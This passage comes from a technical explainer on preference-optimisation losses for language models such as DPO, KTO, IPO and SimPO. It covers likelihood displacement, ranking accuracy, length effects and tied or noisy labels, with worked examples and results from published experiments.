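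KTO's objective therefore does not settle on a compromise between people's preferences and the reference model. DPO pushes a margin towards infinity only when the labels are unanimous, but in this example KTO does so for any majority. Only the shrinking gradient and the decision to stop training keep a KTO policy near its starting point. Whether KTO's behaviour is better depends on why the reference model favoured y_b. If the cause was a fault in the reference model, KTO corrects it more thoroughly. But if y_a is awkwardly written and a slight majority overlooked this, the KL penalty would have preserved some of the reference model's useful preference for y_b. According to the paper's impact statement, siding with the majority also conflicts with many theories of fairness.

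The paper describes this as a result about intransitive feedback, but intransitivity requires a cycle of at least three responses, and here two people disagree about one pair. When the preferences in a cycle are equally strong, splitting the pairs gives every response as many good labels as bad ones, so KTO with equal weights stays at the reference model, as DPO and IPO do.

### Good and bad labels from different prompts

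KTO can also be understood without prospect theory. *PIPA* (2025) shows that it is equivalent to a constrained problem of predicting labels. With β = 1,

σ(s − z₀) = π(y|x) / ( π(y|x) + e^(z₀) π_ref(y|x) )

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that a response is good if good responses are sampled from the policy, bad ones are sampled from the reference model, and bad ones are e^(z₀) times as common as good ones. KTO maximises the average probability given to the correct label.

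Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the more common classification loss, which takes the logarithm of that probability. They prove that, on paired data, the sum of this loss over the two responses is always greater than the DPO loss, so lowering the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Their method, BCO, also replaces z₀ with the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses, which tightens this bound.

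The proof requires good and bad responses to come from the same prompts, and user feedback often violates this. A model that writes well but programs badly gets thumbs-up on essays and thumbs-down on code. Training on these labels may teach it to avoid writing code at all, rather than to avoid writing bad code. Ethayarajh's team ran experiments that discarded good examples, but these don't test for this problem, because random deletion leaves good and bad responses spread over the same kinds of prompt.

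Jung and colleagues created the mismatch deliberately with a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Most good examples came from one set of tasks and most bad examples from another, and only a quarter of the data consisted of prompts with both good and bad examples. On the tasks that supplied the bad examples, KTO performed worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. BCO performed better than that model by giving more weight to bad examples whose prompts resembled those of the good ones. Without this reweighting, BCO also performed worse than the starting model, so the mismatch itself was the main problem.

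On ordinary paired data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement. This result is less certain because every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may be too low for KTO. A low learning rate could explain the smaller gain, but it is less likely to explain the drop below the starting point on the mismatched data.

### Later comparisons

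Later studies have not reproduced a consistent advantage of the size seen on GSM8K in 2024. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs they had generated themselves from GSM8K's training problems, with identical code for every loss. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Parameters | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
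|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 | 51.2 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 15.3 |
| 7 billion | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 80.2 |

The 3-billion-parameter scores are low mainly because that model often didn't give its answer in the required format. KTO scored slightly higher than DPO at two model sizes and lower at two others. In a larger test at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds per method, no variant of DPO, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO itself. As in Jung's experiments, all methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so KTO might have done better with tuning.

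*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also finds little difference between DPO and KTO. Averaged over eight kinds of task, both scored 4.70 on SmolLM 3B, and DPO scored 0.14 higher on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.11 higher on Qwen3 4B.

The most favourable recent result for KTO concerns agents that search the web over many steps. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected complete search sessions and used them to train each of two models separately with KTO, on individually labelled sessions, and with DPO, on pairs built from the same pool. On 200 difficult search questions, KTO raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. For the 27-billion-parameter model, KTO raised accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%, while DPO lowered it to 63.5%. The larger gap between KTO and DPO is only 15 questions, and the paper doesn't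 claim statistical significance. The agents also ran out of time more often after KTO training, with the smaller model's rate rising from 9.5% to 20.0% of questions.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, applied KTO to reasoning models using naturally unbalanced labels, 4,830 good and 2,143 bad. On SciQ, a set of science questions, KTO scored slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning for Qwen3 8B (69.3% against 68.2%) and Qwen3 4B (66.5% against 65.8%), although both methods left the 4B model below its original 68.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, KTO scored much lower than supervised fine-tuning (28.5% against 36.1%).

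None of these studies tests whether prospect theory describes how people judge text. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge the quality of text differently from how they value monetary gambles, and Liu and colleagues say the theory is not guaranteed to carry over to generated text. The experiments support the logistic curve as a way to train on single labels, but it could work equally well if people judged text quite differently from how the theory describes.

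## Why training can make the preferred response less likely

As the worked example for DPO showed, the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the margin. For instance, if the preferred response's log-probability falls from −40 to −43 and the rejected response's falls from −38 to −46, the margin is 5, but the preferred response has only 5% of its original probability.

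*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the lost probability goes

A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that the preferred and rejected responses lose between them goes to other responses. For a single long response this amount is negligible, since a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A drop in the preferred response's probability matters because similar responses, which the model might produce, can become less likely too.

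*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example with three responses. People like A a little more than B, and both far more than C. The reference model produces only A and B, and all the training pairs come from it. Suppose it produces A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the trained policy produces A 9% of the time, B 1% and C 90%. If the labels always favour A, the DPO loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.15, even though the policy now mostly produces the worst response. The original KL penalty would rule this out, because it is infinite when the policy produces something the reference model can't. The DPO loss includes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, which doesn't contain C.

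Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove a more general result. The DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If t is the ratio of a response's policy probability to its reference probability, each of these responses adds a penalty proportional to t log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e (about 0.37), not at t = 1. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it, the best policy under this objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that gradient descent will produce it.

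A fall in the preferred response's probability can also be correct. Under the optimal policy, a response should lose probability whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), which can be true of the preferred response when both responses in a pair are poor. For example, if three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and β = 1, the probability of the middle one should fall from 33% to 11%, even if it appears in the dataset only as the preferred response in pairs with the worst one.

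### How pushing one response down lowers the other

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

preferred: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The margin changes by the difference, ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², because the part of the update that lowers the rejected response then lowers the preferred one by more than the other part raises it. With two parameters and gradients of g_w = (3, 0) and g_l = (4, 2), the changes are 9 − 12 = −3 for the preferred response and 12 − 20 = −8 for the rejected one, as in the opening example.

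Razin and colleagues trace this overlap to the way a language model represents text. The model converts the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, its unembedding. The dot product h · W_z is the token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When each response is a single token, with w preferred and l dispreferred, a DPO step moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W_w − W_l).

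Anything the two tokens have in common cancels out of that difference. Suppose the training pair prefers "No" to "Never", and their vectors differ in only one coordinate, which is 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference is then −1 in that coordinate and zero elsewhere. If these are the only possible answers, a step of size 0.5 along it has the following effect:

| Token | Coordinate | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
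|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | −1.0 | 60% | 21% |
| Never | 3 | −1.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | −2 | +1.0 | 30% | 77% |

"No" is now ten times as likely as "Never" instead of six times, so the loss has improved, but the model usually answers "Yes".

Training also adjusts the token vectors, which pushes the probability of "No" back up. Displacement occurs only when the change in h has the stronger effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if h were fixed, training on a single pair of one-token responses could never lower the probability of the preferred one.

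That result counts against the "squeezing effect", an explanation Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024. In their account, pushing down the rejected response moves its probability mainly to whatever is already most likely. But their analysis holds h fixed, and when h is fixed, the upward push on the preferred response always compensates. Squeezing may still describe where some of the probability ends up. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists it as one of three patterns, alongside both responses becoming less likely together and an especially steep fall for responses that were already unlikely.

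### Experiments with one-word answers

To test the single-token case, Razin and colleagues asked models whether a given statement was something they would say. After brief supervised fine-tuning, each run applied 100 DPO steps to one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over as many as ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Fall in preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
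|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 96% to 27% | None |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 99% to 77% | None |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or long responses. It can happen without any of these: in these runs, an 8-billion-parameter model displaced a one-token answer while training on a single example.

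The reversals of meaning were brief, however. In the OLMo runs where "No" was the preferred response, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points after five steps. By step 100, the large gains were instead in "no" and "No" with a leading space, which together rose by more than 80 points. In the Llama runs where "Sure" was preferred, "Sure" itself had gained 86 points by step 100. But in ordinary training a model usually sees each pair only once or a few times, so it might not recover from an early reversal.

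### A score for finding risky pairs

With longer responses, the model produces a hidden embedding at every position. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of these embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. For example, if H_w = (3, 1), the score is 3 when H_l = (4, 1) and −4 when H_l = (1, 3). The exact theory multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's next-token predictions, and CHES sets all of these coefficients to 1. This approximation is rough, since on average a little over 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets examined.

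Scoring a dataset takes a single forward pass through it. To test the score, Razin and colleagues took subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five points between the lowest and highest scores, and trained a separate copy of each model on each subset. Training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the preferred responses' log-probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring ones raised it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls.

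Length may explain part of this success. Nearly all the embeddings had positive dot products with one another, so a long rejected response tends to raise the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses, while low-scoring pairs often had longer preferred responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data using a version of the score based on average embeddings instead of sums.

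### Training for refusal that reduced refusals

The main experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already tuned to follow instructions, to refuse unsafe requests. It used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety test. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

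After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop was not due to a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Many of the pairs therefore resembled "No" and "Never", and DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal to favour another. Training only on pairs of refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

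The learning rate may have made the damage worse. Razin and colleagues chose 5 × 10⁻⁶, the largest rate that still lowered the loss. This is ten times the rate that the KTO team recommends for DPO on models of about 8 billion parameters.

They also tried three remedies. One added a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred response. Another replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from a variety of models, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The last kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The table shows the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability:

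| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

All three prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the added term did, even though the preferred responses still lost much of their probability. Pairs that contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filtered data probably shifted probability from one refusal to other refusals. A fall in the preferred response's log-probability is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own.

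Filtering discards most of the data, and the 5% kept here is only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again above that. The researchers didn't test whether filtering helps with general instruction-following.

### A low loss with the wrong ranking

The rejected response can also remain more likely than the preferred one after training, as already noted for DPO's optimal policy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A pair can have a positive margin and still be ranked wrongly, because a positive margin only means that training has raised the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's.

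Most of the preference-tuned models tested gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in less than 60% of pairs from common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four well-known models, including Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, did so in 40% to 42% of pairs. These figures are below chance partly because preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their total probability. When log-probabilities were divided by length, the same models scored 53% or 54%.

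The reference model largely determines how hard a ranking is to correct. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log-probability c higher than the preferred one. The margin must then reach c to reverse the order, so the ranking is correct only if the pair's DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this gives the following thresholds:

| Initial lead of the rejected response, c | Loss needed to correct the ranking |
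|---|---|
| 2 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

If c is 20 and training produces a margin of 15, the loss is only 0.20, but the rejected response is still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. In the opening example, where c is 2, the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one even though the loss is much higher, at 0.474.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to see how often DPO reverses a wrong ranking. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs by the time validation loss reached its minimum. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

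"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" concludes that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. But it also uses the shares of AlpacaFarm annotators who preferred each response to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect optimisation would achieve. Without length normalisation, the median accuracy across a range of β values was 93% to 99%. The objective would therefore correct most of those rankings eventually, but training normally stops long before then.

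Longer training isn't an obvious solution. Early in a Pythia training run, ranking accuracy rose with the share of generated answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Later, accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that increasing the margins too much damages abilities the model gained in pretraining. They don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

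Later work has responded to the ranking problem in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO should guarantee correct rankings. They subtract an extra amount from the margin term in the loss, so each pair needs a wider margin. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of conversational ability, from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6%. The gain was smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where the length-adjusted score rose from 25.1% to 26.6%. *FocalPO* (2025) gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly, instead of concentrating on those it gets wrong.

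### Losses that resist displacement

Several repairs make the loss depend on the preferred response's own probability as well as the margin. The simplest is the added likelihood term from the refusal experiment:

L = L_DPO − λ E[ log π(y_w|x) ]

The extra term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. For a small step on one pair, it adds λ‖g_w‖² to the change in the preferred log-probability, so a large enough λ can always keep that log-probability from falling. But it also trains the model to imitate any response labelled as preferred, including the better of two poor ones. In the refusal data, some preferred responses were non-refusals, which may be why filtering worked better. λ also needs tuning. For DPO, the best values were 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama, while IPO needed 1,000 for both because its loss is on a larger scale.

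DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises the preferred response only when its probability falls below the reference model's. With s_w and s_l for the two log-ratios, its loss is

−log σ( β [ s_w − s_l − λ max(0, −s_w) ] )

The penalty can't help with a response that rarely appears in the data. In their three-response example, Gopalan and colleagues found that DPO-Positive and IPO, like DPO, left the best response the least likely when only 10 of the 60 comparisons included it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also concludes that DPO-Positive keeps DPO's basic limitations.

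Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the influence of the rejected response by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

−log σ( β s_w − f β s_l )

The factor f can stay fixed or change linearly during training. A DPO-Shift step changes the preferred log-probability by an amount proportional to (1 − f) g_w · g_l beyond the change from a DPO step. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the researchers found that this extra term was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so DPO-Shift should usually make the preferred response more likely than DPO would. The corresponding term for the margin was negative for 81.7% of pairs, so DPO-Shift usually widens the margin less than DPO does.

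The DPO-Shift paper therefore recommends keeping f close to 1, and reports better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and in direct comparisons of answers. DPO-Shift also loses DPO's exact link to the KL-penalised objective. When f differs from 1, the two implicit rewards have unequal weights, so the partition function no longer cancels and a term (1 − f) β log Z(x) remains.

The table compares the losses on two outcomes with the same margin, using β = 0.1. In the first, the preferred response gains probability. In the second, it loses probability:

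| Loss | Log-ratios of +1 and −4 | Log-ratios of −3 and −8 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| Added likelihood term, λ = 0.1 | 4.374 | 4.774 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.474 | 1.313 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.554 |

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's unnormalised implicit reward, which means training doesn't fully account for responses outside the dataset. The paper adds a term that discourages changes in the pair's total probability. If that total stayed exactly constant, any increase in the margin would raise the preferred response's probability. In the opening example, a margin of 5 would then move the log-probabilities from −40 and −38 to about −37.9 and −40.9.

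### IPO and KTO

IPO's loss also depends only on the margin, so Razin's theory applies to it until the margin reaches its target. In the refusal experiment, IPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability by 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama, compared with 59.2 and 48.1 for DPO. In the one-word tests, the preferred response's probability often fell less with IPO, but the probability of "No" still dropped from 88% to 1% on OLMo. IPO's learning rate was ten times lower in these tests, so the smaller falls don't show that IPO is safer.

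Razin and colleagues didn't test KTO. Its loss depends on each response's own log-ratio, but this protects only weakly against displacement at ordinary settings, because the logistic curve is almost straight near the reference point. With β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, lowering the desirable response's log-ratio from +1 to −3 and the undesirable response's from −4 to −8 raises their combined loss only from 0.876 to 0.884. Reducing the probability of an undesirable response can therefore also reduce that of a similar desirable one, much as in DPO.

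### When displacement is harmless

An open-ended request may have many equally good responses, so when one wording becomes less likely, its probability can move to other good ones. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there. Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are correct, as in mathematics, or when a passing program and a failing one are nearly identical.

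The length of training also matters. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries with DPO and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. Displacement therefore began before any clear harm appeared. The later decline in win rate could have other causes, since repeated training on the same pairs can cause overfitting in many ways.

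The same team designed a loss called SquaredPO, which replaces each log-ratio s in the DPO loss with s · e⁻ˢ. This reduced the share of responses whose probability fell continuously to 4.21% and kept the win rate at about 51% after one, two and four passes. That is more stable than DPO but barely better than the untrained model, probably because the loss flattens very early. For example, if the preferred response's probability hasn't changed and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −5, the SquaredPO loss at the β of 0.01 used here is already down to 0.0006, while DPO's is still 0.668. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for SquaredPO, so a different β might let it learn more.

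## Variants that change the reference, the length scaling or the loss curve

Researchers have proposed dozens of other preference losses since 2023. Most change one of four parts of DPO: the curve that turns a margin into a loss, the reference model, the treatment of length, or the assumption that every label is a clear and correct choice.

The table gives each formula for a single example. Here ℓ is a response's log-probability under the policy, s is its log-ratio, n is its number of tokens, and d = β(s_w − s_l).

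| Part changed | Loss | Formula | Data | Models used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | −log σ(d) | Pairs | Policy, reference |
| Curve | IPO | (s_w − s_l − 1/(2τ))² | Pairs | Policy, reference |
| Curve, reference | SLiC | max(0, δ − ℓ_w + ℓ_l) − λℓ* | Pairs, plus good responses y* | Policy |
| Reference, length | SimPO | −log σ(βℓ_w/n_w − βℓ_l/n_l − γ) | Pairs | Policy |
| Reference, length | ORPO | −ℓ_w/n_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l), where o is the log-odds | Pairs | Policy |
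| Reference | CPO | −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l) − λℓ_w | Pairs | Policy |
| Length | Length-normalised DPO | −log σ(βs_w/n_w − βs_l/n_l) | Pairs | Policy, reference |
| Labels | Rao-Kupper DPO | −log σ(d − α) for a win, −log P(tie) for a tie | Pairs marked as wins or ties | Policy, reference |
| Labels | Conservative DPO | −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d) | Pairs, plus an error rate ε | Policy, reference |

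A seven-billion-parameter reference model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. DPO doesn't have to keep this model in memory during training, so that figure overstates the memory saved by losses that drop it.

### The loss curve

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat learning from pairs as a classification problem. A classifier outputs a number whose sign is its prediction, and statisticians have long used various curves f to penalise wrong answers. Applying such a curve to β times the margin gives a preference loss:

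E[ f(β × margin) ]

If u is β times the margin, the logistic curve log(1 + e⁻ᵘ) gives DPO, the squared curve (u − 1)² gives IPO with τ = β/2, and the hinge curve max(0, 1 − u) gives a loss like SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration). The original SLiC (Zhao et al., 2023) compares raw log-probabilities instead of log-ratios and adds a supervised term.

DPO's link to reinforcement learning holds for every loss curve in this family. The policy that minimises the loss also maximises the KL-penalised objective, if the reward model was fitted with the same curve.

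The next table gives the strength of the update that widens the margin, as a percentage of its strength at a margin of zero, for β = 0.1. It includes two curves that had no counterpart among existing preference losses, the exponential e⁻ᵘ and the Savage loss 1/(1 + eᵘ)²:

| Curve | Margin −50 | Margin 0 | Margin 5 | Margin 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 199% | 100% | 76% | 1.3% |
| Squared (IPO) | 600% | 100% | 50% | −400% |
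| Hinge (SLiC type) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exponential | 14,800% | 100% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Savage | 5% | 100% | 71% | 0.04% |

At a margin of 50, DPO barely increases the margin further, the hinge loss leaves it unchanged and the squared loss reduces it. The losses differ even more on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. A single mislabelled pair could dominate a batch under the exponential loss but would have almost no effect under the Savage loss. KTO similarly gives extreme examples little weight.

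Most training takes place at small margins, where the curves are more alike. Near zero, any smooth loss curve is approximately the sum of a straight line, which rewards a wider margin, and a parabola, which penalises a large one. The parabola's weight relative to the line is half as large for the logistic curve as for the squared one. DPO, which uses the logistic curve, therefore needs twice the β of the squared loss to constrain the policy equally.

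The parabola penalises squared margins on the pairs in the dataset, while the original KL penalty is computed on the policy's own responses. Tang and colleagues tracked the squared margins and the KL divergence while training on summaries. The two rose together while the policy was close to the reference model, although the KL divergence varied far more. With a small β, the policy moved further from the reference model and the two were less closely related.

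The same team compared the loss curves by training policies for 20,000 steps at many values of β and judging them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. With every loss, performance reached a similar peak at a similar KL divergence, then declined as training continued. Performance peaked near β = 1 for the squared losses and near 10 for most of the others, so using one β for all of them would again have made the comparison unfair.

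### Training without a reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token and subtracts a fixed target margin γ. If β = 2, γ = 1, and the preferred response averages −0.4 per token while the rejected one averages −0.3, the value inside σ is 2 × (−0.4 + 0.3) − 1 = −1.2, so the pair starts with a weight of σ(1.2) = 0.77. Under DPO, every pair starts at 0.5, whichever response the model favours.

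SimPO addresses the ranking problem from the previous section because it trains the model to make the preferred response more likely per token than the rejected one, not just more likely than before. The drawback is that when the label disagrees with what the starting model had learned about the two responses, SimPO treats all of that learning as an error to correct.

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that SimPO can be seen as having a uniform reference model, which gives every token the same probability. The reference model's average log-probability per token is therefore the same for all responses and cancels out of the loss. This reference does not protect against bad text, because a policy that stayed close to it would write random tokens.

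In SimPO, a larger target margin γ increases the weight on every pair, so it pushes the policy further from where it started, although Raheja and Pochhi list the margin as SimPO's form of regularisation. The policy stays near its starting point because training begins from the fine-tuned weights, takes small steps and stops early. The gradient also shrinks once the average log-probabilities of the two responses are far enough apart.

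ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) both add a preference term to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The fine-tuning keeps the policy close to those responses, rather than to its own earlier behaviour as a reference model would.

CPO's preference term is the DPO loss without the reference log-probabilities. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If p is 0.8 for the preferred response and 0.6 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1.5. The log-odds then differ by 0.98, while the log-probabilities differ by 0.29.

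ORPO combines supervised and preference training to save a stage, but Gorbatovski et al. found that separating them again worked better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined version had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 14.8%. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ORPO's preference term alone scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. They also show algebraically that the preference term already contains −log p for the preferred response, so the supervised term partly duplicates the preference term.

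*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) replaces the reference model with the fine-tuning data it was trained on. The loss adds −log π(y|x) on those examples, which approximates the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. This penalty is large when the policy stops producing the kind of text in the fine-tuning data, but it does little to discourage new kinds of text. The method also requires access to that data, which the developers of many open models don't release.

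### Length

DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a small change that affects every token counts for more in a long response. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, in good and bad responses alike:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 200 |
| Reference log-probability, at 0.8 per token | −4.5 | −44.6 |
| Log-ratio after the change | +0.2 | +2.0 |
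| Log-ratio per token | +0.01 | +0.01 |

If the long response is preferred, the margin is now 1.8 and the DPO loss has fallen, though the policy has learned nothing about what made that response better. If the short response is preferred, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.01 would have had the same effect. Preferred responses are usually longer in common datasets, so DPO can reduce its loss partly by making long text more likely in general.

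Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. In the example, the normalised margin is zero, so the loss doesn't change. The loss falls only if the tokens of the preferred response gain more on average than those of the rejected one. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025), which introduced this version, reports shorter responses, better performance and less sensitivity to settings than with DPO.

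Normalising by length has drawbacks. When two responses differ in length, it divides DPO's β log Z(x) term by two different numbers, so, as with DPO-Shift, the partition function no longer cancels. It also reduces the influence of decisive tokens. If one token makes a response wrong, and training lowers that token's log-probability by 4, the average log-probability falls by 0.2 in a response of 20 tokens but by only 0.02 in one of 200.

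The table also shows why losses without a reference model often need length normalisation. CPO and the original SLiC compare raw log-probabilities, so the long response's log-probability starts 40 below the short one's. In DPO, the reference model removes this initial gap.

Per-token averages are much smaller than sums over tokens, so β has to be larger. In the tuned runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best β for SimPO ranged from 0.5 to 20 across six combinations of model and task, while the best for DPO ranged from 0.003 to 0.1.

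### Ties and wrong labels

The Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties between two responses. Developers commonly discard pairs whose responses are similar in quality, as the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2 did. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping such pairs in the training data in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For Chinese-to-English translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two closest in score as a tied pair, labelling the slightly higher-scoring one as preferred.

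Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translations worse at nearly every KL divergence and kept the policy closer to the reference model. The second effect is expected, because DPO's best margin is zero when people choose each response half the time. Training on many near-random labels therefore keeps the relative probability of the two responses in each pair close to its value under the reference model.

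The researchers then replaced Bradley-Terry with two older models that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference in quality exceeds a threshold α:

P(y_w wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

With α set to log 3, about 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At d = 2, the better response wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Training on a win widens the margin, as in DPO, while training on a tie pulls it towards zero. The Davidson model behaves similarly, but its pull is weaker. When ties were labelled as ties, both versions could train on the extra pairs without the loss of quality seen in DPO, and the policy again stayed closer to the reference model.

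The win formula has the same form as SimPO's loss, with α in place of γ, so a fixed target margin can be read as an assumption about how large a difference people need before they state a preference.

Wrong labels need a different correction. Suppose 90% of people prefer y_w, but recording errors flip 10% of the labels. The dataset then shows a preference of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With β = 0.1, this lowers DPO's optimal margin from 22 to 15. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 mixes in another 10% of flipped labels, which lowers the margin further, to 11. This gives each pair a finite target, with a margin of 22 when the label is unanimous, but it doesn't undo the noise.

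The unbiased correction works in the opposite direction. Writing L(d) for the DPO loss, it uses

[ (1 − ε) L(d) − ε L(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε)

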